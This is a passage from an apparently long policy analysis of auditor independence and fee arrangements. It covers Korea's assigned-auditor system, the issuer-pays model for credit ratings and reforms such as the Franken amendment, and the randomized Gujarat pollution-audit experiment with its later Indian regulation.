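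The complaint about lack of knowledge is plausible, because a company in the normal cycle has to change auditor at least twice every nine years, when the assignment begins and when it ends, compared with about once in 20 years at the American rate of switching. Complaints about unreasonable demands are harder to assess, because managers would probably complain this way about any auditor that had become less willing to defer to them.

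In June 2023 the FSC (2023) replied that experts generally thought the reforms had made company accounts more transparent. It acknowledged the cost but kept the cycle of six free years and three assigned years. The accounting profession had suggested either extending the free period to nine years, which would have needed a new law, or cutting the assigned period to two, which the government could have done by decree. Most of the relief the FSC gave concerned other rules. Companies with assets below 2 trillion won got five more years, until 2029, before auditors would have to check the internal controls of the whole corporate group. The FSC also promised guidelines for applying the standard audit hours more flexibly.

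Some well-governed companies can now postpone the assignment of an auditor. Samil PwC's *GAAS* (2025) reproduces the official notice naming the first three as KT&G, KB Financial and Hyundai Motor Securities. Seven private experts assessed the applicants. A successful company gets one three-year extension, so it chooses its own auditor for nine years before the regulator assigns one for three. The FSC preferred a deferral to a permanent exemption, and Asia Business Daily lists an independent and expert audit committee among the planned criteria. Treating a good committee as a temporary substitute for assignment is sensible if outsiders can recognise one, but a company can improve its committee's membership on paper more easily than it can make the members willing to confront management.

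### When companies can choose again

The first large group of companies finished their three years with assigned auditors in 2023 and could choose their own auditors again. Since then the regulators have worried that fees are too low. The average fee at listed companies fell 7% before adjusting for inflation, from 265 million won in 2023 to 246 million won in 2026, according to 아시아투데이's *금감원, 회계법인 ‘저가 수임’ 경고…감사시간 줄면 즉시 감리*.

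권, in *삼일 '금융사', 삼정 '현대차' 잡았다…회계 빅4, 대형사 수주전 마무리*, describes the contest for the 2026 audits as the fiercest yet among the four biggest accounting firms. One person in the industry compared the price-cutting to phone companies poaching each other's subscribers. Some large companies had just finished a term with an assigned auditor, while others had completed three years with an auditor they chose and could switch. Hyundai Motor changed auditors, while KB Financial kept its existing one.

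Lower fees are not necessarily a problem. Competition may be removing the premium that assigned auditors could charge. The 2026 average is also still about twice the 2017 figure, although the two figures come from different bodies and may not be strictly comparable. The FSS is worried that auditors are making up for lower fees by assigning fewer staff and spending less time. In June 2026 it told the heads of 12 audit practices that it would immediately inspect any audit whose hours had fallen too far without a good reason.

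The FSC followed in October with a plan to examine by year-end the accounts of companies whose audit hours had dropped sharply. 박 (2026) notes in *금융위, 감사시간 급감 기업 연내 점검···회계사 선발인원도 재검토* that clients were also asking for discounts because auditors now use AI. Audit firms had told the FSS that checking an AI system's work still takes considerable staff time.

A regulator that assigns auditors could also set their fees, but it would have to know how much work each company's audit needs. Without competing bids to reveal a mistake, it could overpay the auditor or set a fee so low that the auditor skimps on the work. Korea regulates audit hours and lets the company and auditor agree on the price. It has not combined assignment with payment from a central pool, as the Gujarat experiment did, so an assigned auditor still has to collect its fee from the company it may have criticised.

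The FSC has instead sought to reward good work. *우수 회계법인에 상위 상장사 감사 허용⋯규정변경 예고* (성, 2026) describes a proposal to let firms in the second-highest group audit companies with assets of 2 to 5 trillion won, which only the top group had been allowed to audit. To qualify, a firm would need a quality score of at least 95% of the top group's average, or a place in the top 20% of its own group. Auditors would then win business by satisfying the regulator, which is an improvement only if its scores measure audit quality rather than how neatly the audits are documented.

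Financial regulators will begin reviewing the whole system from scratch in 2027, according to 이데일리's *주기적 지정감사제 원점 재검토 앞두고…금융위, 저가 수임 감리 착수* (2026). Fees are well above their old level, and some researchers have been unable to confirm that audits have improved.

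## Credit ratings: attempts to reform fees paid by bond issuers

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debt, usually given as a grade from AAA down. Investors use ratings to choose bonds, but the borrower that issues the bond (the issuer) usually chooses and pays the agency. Three agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, produced about 95% of outstanding ratings, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Company auditors are not allowed to take a fee that depends on their opinion, but before 2008, agencies rating mortgage securities typically earned a fee only if the issuer liked their opinion enough to use it.

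### From subscribers to issuers

Rating agencies once made their money by selling books of ratings to investors. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in 1974 (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, 2011). One reason, according to Financial History (2015), was that investors who had not paid for the books could get the ratings from those who had. Charging issuers avoided this problem because an issuer with a good rating wants everyone to see it.

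In 1975 the SEC tied the capital that securities brokers had to hold to the ratings of their bonds, counting only ratings from a new category of officially recognised agencies. A recognised agency's rating was then worth money to an issuer even if investors learned little from it.

Moody's and S&P rate almost every corporate bond that has a rating, so an issuer gains little by looking for a friendlier agency. Issuers had more to gain in structured finance, where a bank pools loans, often mortgages, and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches, with the safest layer repaid first. The bank could show a planned deal to several agencies, which reviewed it for free, and then hire the one with the most favourable view. ProgramBusiness' *Credit Rating Agencies to Receive More Detailed Info, Independence* describes this practice, known as ratings shopping. Brian Clarkson, then president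 of Moody's rating business, acknowledged in 2008 that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on".

The agencies risked losing a lot of revenue by being strict. Structured finance reportedly brought in 53% of Moody's revenue by the first quarter of 2007, and a few banks controlled the work. In one SEC sample, 12 banks and other arrangers accounted for 80% of deals backed by subprime mortgages (home loans to riskier borrowers).

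### Why the fee rewards leniency

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a bond that is equally likely to be good or bad. Only a bad bond can default. The rating agency announces its fee, studies the bond with an imperfect method, and shows the issuer the rating it proposes. The issuer either pays to have the rating published or turns it down, then sets the bond's price.

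Some investors in the model are "trusting" and take a published rating at face value. The others understand the agency's incentives. A favourable rating persuades trusting investors to buy more, but an unfavourable one can only put buyers off, so the issuer pays the agency's fee only if the rating is favourable.

An agency that believes a bond is bad can still call it good. If the bond defaults, investors discover the deception and ignore the agency's ratings from then on. The agency gains by inflating the rating when

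fee > *a* × *d* × *R*

where *a* is the probability that the agency's method gives the right answer, *d* is the probability that a bad bond defaults, and *R* is the value of the future profits the agency would lose.

Suppose the method is right 90% of the time, bad bonds default 20% of the time, and the agency's future profits are worth $4 million. Inflating a rating then carries an expected loss of $720,000, which is more than a $500,000 fee would bring in. If a boom cuts the default rate of bad bonds to 10%, the expected loss falls to $360,000 and the agency gains by inflating. Booms may also bring in more investors who trust ratings, which would make a good rating more valuable to the issuer and let the agency charge more for it.

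Ratings shopping can mislead investors even if every agency is honest. An honest agency that is right 90% of the time will approve 10% of bad bonds by mistake. If an issuer consults two such agencies with independent errors, the chance that at least one approves a bad bond is 19%, and with three it is 27%. The issuer publishes the favourable opinion and investors never see the others. In the model, investors and issuers together do better with one honest agency than with two, although two honest agencies are better than one that inflates its ratings.

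This result depends on some investors never asking why a bond has only one rating. Bolton and colleagues cite Adelino's study of mortgage securities, which makes this assumption plausible. The interest rate that investors initially demanded helped predict later losses in the lower tranches but not in the AAA tranches, as if AAA buyers knew nothing beyond the rating.

The model is probably also too optimistic because it assumes that investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied, which the economists themselves call somewhat extreme. An agency that can blame an honest mistake has less to fear than the formula implies.

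### Did issuers' money raise ratings?

Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did. Jiang and colleagues compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, so differences in bond quality could not explain the results. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The increase was confined to bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, those with higher expected fees or weaker credit quality.

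A general change in S&P's standards would not easily explain that pattern, though some other change at S&P in 1974 could have affected the same bonds. The comparison also cannot show which agency had been right, because S&P might have been too strict before 1974 and become more accurate when it raised its ratings.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) supports that more favourable reading. When agencies switched to issuer fees, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to those of agencies that still charged investors. Perhaps issuers shared more information with an agency they had hired, or the new income paid for more analysis. But the study covers the first years of issuer fees for corporate bonds, when issuers rarely shopped for ratings, so it is weak evidence about mortgage securities three decades later.

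Bolton and colleagues survey several studies of those later years that fit their model. Griffin and Tang examined collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from pools of other debts, and found that agencies often overrode their own models, mostly to enlarge the AAA tranche. Larger adjustments were followed by more downgrades. Of the AAA tranches in the sample, 98.6% failed to meet the agencies' own stated standard for AAA. He, Qian and Strahan found that mortgage securities sold during the boom of 2004 to 2006 lost more value if they came from large issuers than if they came from small ones.

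These studies cannot separate the effect of the fee from ordinary overconfidence, because they have no comparison group of similar securities rated at investors' expense. The evidence on ratings shopping is mixed. Two studies found that deals with a single rating were downgraded more often and more sharply, as one would expect if issuers had hidden a worse opinion. But Griffin and Tang found no sign that deals with several ratings defaulted less.

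Rating agencies have long argued that no single fee is worth damaging their reputation. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, which compares issuer-paid with investor-paid ratings from 1997 to 2007, notes that several studies found that the fee model affects the average level of ratings. Becker and Milbourn's results also count against the agencies' argument. They found that corporate bond ratings rose as Fitch gained market share, although competition might have been expected to reward the most reliable agency.

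### The 2008 New York agreement

Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached an agreement with the three big rating agencies in June 2008. The agencies would charge for their preliminary reviews of mortgage securities whether or not the bank then hired them. They would also disclose which deals banks had submitted for review, so that investors could see when a bank had consulted an agency but not hired it. Mondo Visione's *Attorney General Cuomo Announces Landmark Reform Agreements* (2008) reproduces Cuomo's announcement.

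When an agency charges for its review, the issuer owes the fee whatever the outcome. In the earlier example, an agency that doubted a bond earned $500,000 by approving it and nothing by rejecting it. With a review fee, the agency would earn the $500,000 either way, so it would gain nothing extra on that deal by approving the bond.

In Bolton and colleagues' model, paying rating agencies in advance removes their incentive to inflate ratings, but issuers can still shop for favorable ones. A bank could pay for three ratings and publish only the highest. The disclosures under the agreement would show investors that an agency had reviewed the deal, but not what it had concluded. Bolton and colleagues recommended automatically publishing every rating an issuer had paid for.

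The economists also warned that an agency that has already been paid has less reason to work hard. If careful analysis is expensive and nobody can check it, the agency does as little as possible, issuers learn that its opinion is worthless, and the market for ratings collapses. They therefore wanted a regulator to oversee the agencies' methods. The same problem arises whenever an escrow account guarantees an inspector's fee and nobody checks the inspection.

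The agreement also did not address future business. The model treats each deal separately, but a bank that brought an agency 20 deals a year could punish it for a low rating by taking the next 19 elsewhere. Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that repeated dealings could recreate the incentive to inflate ratings.

A fund manager quoted by Jackson (2008), in *Cuomo, Rating Agencies Announce Agreement on RMBS; Will Rate Lenders*, objected that the agencies would collect more revenue and face no penalty for past conduct. According to American Banker's *Rating Agencies Enter Into Cooperation Agreement*, the agreement's fee rules covered only securities backed by riskier mortgages and ran for 42 months, including six months for the agencies to put them into effect. The agreement was therefore due to end in December 2011. The market for such securities had largely collapsed by then, so the agreement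 was never tested in a boom.

### The Franken amendment

Senator Al Franken of Minnesota proposed to take the choice of rating agency away from issuers. In May 2010 the Senate adopted his amendment to its financial reform bill by 64 votes to 35, with 11 Republicans in favour, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 146*. The Retirement Income Journal reported that Christopher Dodd, the Democrat who chaired the Senate's banking committee, opposed it.

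The amendment would have created a Credit Rating Agency Board under the SEC's supervision. Investors' representatives would hold a majority of the seats, and the board would also include at least one representative of issuers, one of rating agencies and one independent member. An issuer wanting a first rating for a structured product would have to apply to the board, which would pick a qualified agency by lottery, rotation or some other method. The board could not consider the issuer's preference. An agency could decline an assignment but would have to explain why in writing.

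The board would evaluate each agency every year, comparing the accuracy of its ratings with its competitors' and examining its methods. It could then give more assignments to the agencies that performed better. Issuers would still pay, and agencies could set their own fees, as long as they were reasonable, unless the board decided that rules on fees were necessary.

The amendment would have reduced the threat of lost business, which the New York agreement left in place. But an issuer unhappy with its assigned rating could still have bought another from an agency of its choice. The amendment would have made it illegal to pass off a later rating as the assigned one, so careful investors could have told them apart, though more trusting investors might still have looked only at the higher grade.

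### Who would hold the fee

The final Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 did not create the board. Section 939F instead required the SEC to study the assignment of rating agencies and then set up a system by rule, "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate". The SEC had to use Franken's design unless it found a better one. The quoted words gave the SEC room not to act, although the section is otherwise worded as a mandate.

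In its *Solicitation of Comment To Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011), the SEC asked who should handle the money. Some of the old conflict of interest might remain if issuers paid agencies directly, but if the board collected the fees and passed them on, it would act somewhat like an escrow holder and bear the costs of safeguarding and accounting for other people's money. The SEC also asked who would have a claim to a fee if the board became insolvent, and whether the board should release the fee when it chose the agency or when the agency delivered its rating.

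Another option was to pay half the fee at the start and the rest over the life of the bond, with payments stopping if the bond defaulted. With a $500,000 fee, an agency might get $250,000 immediately and $50,000 a year for five years. If the bond defaulted after the second annual payment, the agency would not receive the remaining $150,000. The fee would therefore depend on how the bond performed instead of on the agency's rating, as it had under the old arrangement.

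The board would then need a rule for who receives the $150,000. Returning it to the issuer would reward the party whose bond had failed. Giving it to investors would cover very little of their losses, and the SEC wondered whether they would come to expect compensation. The SEC also asked whether the agency should lose the money only if it had given the bond a high rating. That would be fairer to an agency that had warned investors, but it would give every agency a reason to rate bonds too low.

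### Objections to assignment

Critics argued that agencies with guaranteed work would stop competing on quality. The Cato Institute's *A Notch Above?* makes this case against a later version of Franken's plan. At a congressional hearing in 2021, Nadler of the rating agency Kroll said that assignment might discourage thorough research and prevent investors from choosing, according to SIFMA's *HFSC NRSRO Hearing*. (SIFMA is a trade association for the securities industry.)

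The American think tank CEPR (2010) replied that the SEC could easily keep a record of each agency's accuracy. Franken's amendment allowed the board to use such a record when it assigned work. Robert Rhee, a law professor who spoke at the same hearing as Nadler, warned that opening the market to more agencies could instead start a "race to the bottom". The model by Bolton and colleagues gives that warning some support, since adding a second honest agency to the model does harm by letting issuers shop between the two.

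Keeping a useful record of agencies' accuracy is harder than CEPR suggested, because highly rated bonds rarely default. Suppose an agency gives its top grade to 50 securities that each have a 1% chance of defaulting within five years, which is far too high for that grade. If the defaults are independent, there is a 61% chance that none occurs and the agency's record looks perfect. Defaults also tend to cluster in crises, so a lenient agency could look accurate throughout a boom. The board would therefore have to judge agencies' methods as well as their results.

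Another objection was that investors would treat an assigned rating as officially endorsed and do less checking themselves. The SEC asked whether investors would see the board's role as a "stamp of approval". Franken's answer was to put a disclaimer on every assigned rating, stating that the government had not evaluated or approved it. The disclaimer might have had little effect, but the government had recognised certain agencies since 1975, so assignment would have added to an existing problem.

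The SEC also warned that an agency might adjust a rating to suit the board, which could itself come under political pressure, and that an assigned agency with no rival bidder might overcharge. Companies in South Korea say that assigned auditors overcharge them. The SEC suggested comparing an assigned agency's fees with those for additional, unassigned ratings. This is a sensible check, although an issuer might willingly pay more for a rating from an agency it had chosen.

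The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, thought assignment too elaborate and proposed letting outside firms challenge ratings before the Federal Reserve. If a challenge succeeded, the security would carry the maximum capital charge until an agency issued a rating that the challenger supported or the issuer obtained a rating from another agency. This resembles a back-check and would make inaccurate ratings more likely to be exposed without changing who pays. But allowing the issuer to turn to another agency would let it shop for a favorable rating again.

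### What happened after 2010

SEC staff published the *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* in December 2012, five months after the deadline. The commissioners expressed no view on it. The staff had reviewed 32 comment letters, six of them from rating agencies, according to JD Supra. According to the law firm Orrick, they considered an assignment system, changes to an existing rule on conflicts of interest, and other ways of paying agencies. They recommended a roundtable on these options, and the SEC held one on 14 May 2013.

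The SEC never set up an assignment system. Section 939F is still in the U.S. Code in 2026, and its unchanged wording leaves the decision to the commission.

The House Financial Services Committee's *Commercial Credit Rating Reform Act* (2022), a discussion draft, revived the idea of assignment and would have extended it to corporate bonds. An issuer could ask the board for up to three ratings, each from a different agency chosen by lottery or blind rotation. The issuer could buy more ratings only after filing a prospectus, the document that describes a bond to investors. This would have made shopping for favorable ratings harder than under Franken's plan, but Congress did not enact the draft.

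To limit dependence on any single client, American regulators bar a rating agency from issuing or maintaining a rating at the request of a client that supplied 10% or more of its revenue in the previous financial year. This rule is stricter than the 15% threshold for auditors, which at first leads only to extra review. In March 2026 the SEC refused a temporary exemption to Egan-Jones, a small agency that had received an unexpectedly large order from one client. Egan-Jones (2026) complained that the rule favours large competitors and argued that its own ratings involve fewer conflicts because most of its business comes from investors.

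That argument deserves some scepticism, partly because Egan-Jones has an interest in it. An insurer buying a bond may also want a generous rating as much as the issuer does, since a higher rating can reduce the capital it must hold against losses. At the end of 2025 American insurers held $512 billion of bonds with private ratings, which agencies do not publish, according to Realtid's *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen*. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago found these bonds to be about three steps riskier on average than bonds with equivalent public ratings, roughly the distance from A to BBB. Because the finding covers private ratings in general, it does not isolate the effect of who paid or show that any particular agency was too generous.

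Egan-Jones issued more than 3,200 private ratings in 2025 with about 25 analysts, a pace its founder attributes to investment in technology, including AI. Several weeks before October 2026, the SEC ruled that the firm would not be a recognised agency for bonds or asset-backed securities (Jarvis 2026, *Egan-Jones Taps Ex-SEC Examiner To Oversee Ratings*). Investors' representatives would have held a majority on Franken's board, and some of them might also have preferred lenient agencies.

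## Factory pollution audits in Gujarat: a central pool tested by experiment

Congress never created Franken's rating board, and no major economy has adopted a general audit fund, so nobody knows how well either would have worked. In the Indian state of Gujarat, however, the pollution regulator let researchers test a similar idea on real factories. For two years, some plants had auditors they had not chosen and did not pay, while others went on hiring their own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, compared the two groups. (The colleagues were Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan.)

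### Audits that sold for less than they cost

In 1995 farmers sued the state government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court responded by requiring independent audits of polluting plants, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which helped fund the experiment. The audits supplemented inspections by the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which had too few staff for the about 20,000 plants it regulated.

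Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in waste water and chimney gas, and sent a report to the plant and the board. The safeguards looked strict. Auditors had degrees in relevant sciences and worked in teams of four, and each team could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could keep a plant for no more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. If a plant filed no report, the board could close it or cut off its water and electricity.

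Low prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), and plants that disclosed a price had paid about 24,000 on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. The researchers' longer report to their funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), adds that many of the most reputable auditors had scaled back or closed their audit business because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

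The board did not trust the reports and barely used them. Manufacturers then asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the board never acted on them. In 2010 the court refused and told the board to use the data, according to a teaching case from the Harvard Kennedy School (2016).

### The four changes

The researchers started with 633 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, that appeared to need an audit. They put a random half under new rules. Some plants in both groups turned out to be exempt, and removing them left 473, with 233 under the new rules and 240 under the old ones.

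Plants under the new rules had to accept an auditor the researchers picked at random. More audit firms volunteered for this work than the researchers needed. Each successful firm received plants in proportion to its number of teams.

A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). The researchers based the fee on the board's charges for sampling, plus a small margin. The plant could not withhold the money, and the auditor could not use the plant's lack of alternatives to demand more, as assigned auditors in South Korea can.

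Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' visits. College staff arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The colleges audited only a more polluting class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors they checked. If each visit has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who invents figures at five visits has a 67% chance of being back-checked on at least one of them.

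In the first year, auditors earned the same fee however accurate they were. They knew the results would be used for quality control and may have expected to lose the work if they did badly, but the researchers had announced no penalty.

In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

(auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

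The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, and dividing the gap between the auditor's reading and the back-check by it puts different pollutants on one scale. If an auditor reports 140 units where the back-check finds 230, and the standard deviation is 100, the score is −0.9. The researchers averaged the water scores and the air scores separately, then averaged the two results. A score of zero meant the auditor's readings matched the back-checks on average.

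The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average was still 45,000, so the bonus did not raise the total cost. An audit firm with 15 plants to audit would earn 262,500 rupees (about $5,250) more in the top band than in the bottom one. A weakness of the formula is that opposite errors cancel out, so it penalises consistent bias more than careless measurement. An auditor who reads one pollutant too high and another too low can still score well.

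### Readings just below the limit

Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants audited under the old rules. For suspended particulate matter, the fine dust in chimney smoke, the auditors had put 93% of these plants within the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and 73% between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found only 19% in that band and 59% above the limit.

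The back-checks did not show the same bunching, as they would have if plants had been cleaning their smoke just enough to comply. Plants also knew their audit dates in advance and could have run their cleaning equipment only on those days. This might explain some of the gap between the auditors' readings and the back-checks, but it does not easily explain why so many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one just under the limit, because a very low reading might look suspicious and a high one would displease the client.

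Across all the pollutants compared, 44% of the back-check readings were above the limit, compared with only about 16% of the readings in the auditors' reports. From this difference, the researchers estimate that 29% of readings were falsely reported as compliant, a figure calculated before rounding. The estimate may not describe the whole market exactly, because they chose the back-checked plants partly to cover auditors who were also working under the new rules.

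The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, and reduced the average understatement of pollution by nearly 70%. Some misreporting continued. Auditors under the new rules reported 39% of dust readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

### The same auditors under both sets of rules

Audit firms had volunteered for the new system, so it might simply have attracted the honest ones. To check this, the researchers used the firms that worked under both sets of rules at once (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second). They compared each of these firms' reports on plants assigned to it with its reports on plants that had hired it.

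The same audit firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when they worked under the new rules. Their pollution readings were also 0.13 standard deviations higher. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, that is a difference of about 27 milligrams per litre, nearly as large as the legal limit of 30. When the researchers compare each firm's readings directly with back-checks, the effect is similar in size but not statistically significant, because they had far fewer back-checks.

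This comparison is good evidence that the rules changed how auditors behaved, because each firm had the same owners, skills and equipment in both groups. It also counts against the idea that auditors became more honest merely because they were better off or knew researchers were watching, since either should have affected all of a firm's work.

Some psychologists argue that an auditor deeply involved with a client cannot stay impartial, whatever the incentives. The Gujarat result is a weak test of that view, because these auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, whereas a company's financial auditor may work with the same managers for months.

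### What the second year suggests about bonuses

During the first year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules fell from one season to the next. When the bonus began, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system, then began to fall again. The researchers think it fell because plants became cleaner and jumped because auditors reported more accurately.

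The timing fits, but all the auditors under the new rules became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so there was no comparison group with back-checks and no bonus. At the start of the second year, the researchers also reassigned plants to auditors, and more audit firms took part. They also showed each auditor how its first-year readings would have scored, which might have improved its work even without a bonus. Higher readings are also not necessarily more accurate, and the researchers had no first-year back-checks under the old rules to compare them with.

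The bonus probably helped, but some of the improvement occurred without it. Auditors under the new rules reported higher pollution from the start of the first year, when their fees did not depend on accuracy.

### Less pollution from the worst plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new rules. J-PAL, the four economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution showed no clear change.

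The drop was concentrated in the dirtiest fifth of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. This makes sense because the board was far more likely to punish extreme violations, so more honest audits mattered most to the dirtiest plants. A plant at up to one and a half times the limit received a closure warning or lost its utilities in less than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% for a plant above ten times the limit.

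The size of the drop is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, their estimate fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They had reason to believe the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had a history of violations.

The researchers tested extra government inspections at the same time. They hired recently retired board staff to visit a random half of plants more often, which roughly doubled inspections from two to four a year. The board cited more of these plants for violations, but preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution. The estimated fall was about 0.1 standard deviations, so more inspections may have had an effect the study was too small to detect. Even so, better audits look like the more promising use of money.

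The researchers estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution equipment, and brought benefits of about $7,300 per plant. They call these figures tentative because the harm done by the pollution and the full cost of reducing it are both hard to measure.

### How much credit the pool deserves

Each plant under the new rules got the whole package, so the experiment shows that the package worked but not how much the central pool contributed. Testing every combination of the three first-year changes would have meant splitting the plants into eight groups of about 59, too small for useful estimates.

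In the earlier inequality, random assignment removed the threat of dismissal, and the central pool removed the threat of non-payment. Back-checks raised the chance of exposure, and the bonus raised the cost of inaccuracy. In the invented example, honesty became more profitable once the chance of exposure passed 9.8%, so back-checks on 20% of visits might have worked on their own if exposure led to a serious penalty.

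Duflo and colleagues argue that back-checks alone would be a weak incentive because a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor find clients. They also see little value in a central pool if plants can still choose their own auditor, or in random assignment if the fee does not cover the cost of the work. These arguments are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

Without back-checks, the pool might have made matters worse by nearly doubling the reward for inventing data. Under the old system, an auditor who invented the figures kept the whole average fee of 24,000 rupees. The new system paid 45,000 rupees, and a dishonest auditor could have kept all of it. An honest auditor kept about 19,000, because the researchers estimated that taking and testing the samples properly, including travel, cost about 26,000.

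Some separate evidence suggests that back-checks mattered. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked at a plant under the old rules became more accurate at other plants under those rules, perhaps because they realised they could be caught there too. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher pay reduced corruption only when officials were fairly likely to be audited. No comparable evidence isolates the effect of the pool.

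The pool's money came from research funds, so the experiment did not test whether plants would pay into a pool or what would happen if it ran short. The researchers also ran the lottery and had no stake in any plant's results, whereas a government running the same system might want to protect a large employer. Because the experiment lasted only two years, the colleges had little time to start colluding with the auditors they checked, a long-run danger the researchers acknowledge.

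Pollution is also unusually easy to re-measure. A second team can sample the same pipe within days, although the true level may have changed by then. Repeating a company audit would take weeks of expert work, and two honest auditors might still disagree about what a loan is worth. Back-checks are likely to be less effective when the inspector's job is mainly to make judgements.

gulzar05 (2015), a blogger, questioned whether anyone needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors are more honest than auditors chosen and paid by the firms they audit. He called the old system a "disingenuous" baseline because it was so obviously bad. He has a point about the baseline, and a similar reform would probably achieve less where auditors are already fairly honest. But it was not obvious that plants would pollute less as a result, and he conceded that the study helped overcome resistance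 inside the board.

### What Gujarat adopted

The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but they needed the High Court's consent because the court had created the audit scheme. 3ie dates the reform to 23 January 2015. That March, the board introduced software that assigns auditors at random, so neither its officials nor the auditors can influence the assignment.

| | Old system | Experiment | Gujarat after the 2015 reform |
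|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Plant | Researchers, at random | Board's software, at random |
| Fee | Negotiated | Flat; linked to accuracy in the second year | Fixed in advance |
| Who bears the cost | Plant | Research funds | Plant |
| Independent back-checks | None | 20% of visits | None as of 2019 |

It is unclear whether Gujarat also adopted a central pool. The researchers' grant report, as copied on Grantome, refers to "central payment" of audits, but J-PAL mentions only that plants pay a fixed cost. If plants pay the auditor directly, they can still pay late.

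The board had approved back-checks by academic experts, but in 2019 its officials were still reviewing audit reports themselves. A former official told 3ie that the board had taken up only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie suspected that the delay was due to a lack of staff and money, or to the influence of existing auditors. Auditors probably had the most reason to oppose back-checks, since random assignment and a fixed fee would have suited many of them.

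An order reproduced in Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) still provided for random assignment in the 2020–21 audits. But India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), found serious problems when it examined audit reports on 26 industrial sites for 2017–18 and 2018–19. Only six included the total amount of pollution the site released into the air, and it was calculated correctly in only one of those. Some air readings did not match the board's own inspections or data from automatic monitors. The board did not publish the reports, and CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a May 2022 report, concluded that the scheme's purpose was "defeated".

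This does not show that random assignment failed, because CAG did not compare assigned auditors with auditors chosen by plants. Many of the sites it examined were also large, such as power stations and refineries, unlike the smaller plants in the experiment. But back-checks should catch mismatched readings, and the board had not introduced back-checks.

The board was also badly short of staff. The state abolished 223 of the board's posts in 2018, although the number of permits the board had issued had more than tripled since 2008. Honest audits had reduced pollution in the experiment because the worst plants expected punishment. The board could act against a few dozen very dirty plants, but it might not cope with every such plant in the state.

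### Later trials and the national rules

The same researchers have since tested other ways of controlling pollution. In Surat, 344 factories had automatic monitors that sent live readings from their chimneys, which reduced the need to trust an auditor. A random half joined a market in pollution permits and emitted 20% to 30% less than the others, according to J-PAL. Both groups had monitors, so the result is evidence for the market rather than the monitoring. In Maharashtra, the researchers studied a scheme that publishes star ratings of plants based on government tests. Pilot results suggested that a public rating made a plant more likely to receive a legally actionable notice from the regulator. Publishing Gujarat's audit reports might also make them harder for its board to ignore.

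Odisha, on India's east coast, planned a system similar to the central pool. Under a circular from the Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017), the board would choose auditors at random and pay them at a rate it set. Medium-risk plants would pay the board a fixed annual fee, 25,000 rupees for the larger ones. In return, plants that submitted an audit would be exempt from routine inspection. But 3ie found in 2019 that Odisha had not put any changes into effect. Other states had no existing body of auditors like Gujarat's, and national rules still let plants certify their own compliance.

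In August 2025, the national government issued the Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025), which require registered auditors to be randomly assigned to projects but leave the amount and payment of fees to later guidelines. In March 2026 it put the National Productivity Council in charge of certifying, monitoring and disciplining auditors. Hindustan Times' *National Productivity Council to strengthen environmental compliance mechanisms* explains that the council is part of the commerce ministry's network and answers to a department that promotes industry. The council may therefore face some pressure to be lenient with factories. Its listed duties include monitoring auditors' performance, but not specifically back-checks.

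By June 2026 the environment minister was calling the audits mandatory, according to Asianet Newsable's *Govt rolls out third-party environmental audits to curb illegal mining*. But the rules also let auditors accept work assigned by a project's developer. Unless the guidelines prevent such audits from counting towards compliance, a developer could again choose its own auditor.

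## Planning and environmental review: applicants fund an account that others control

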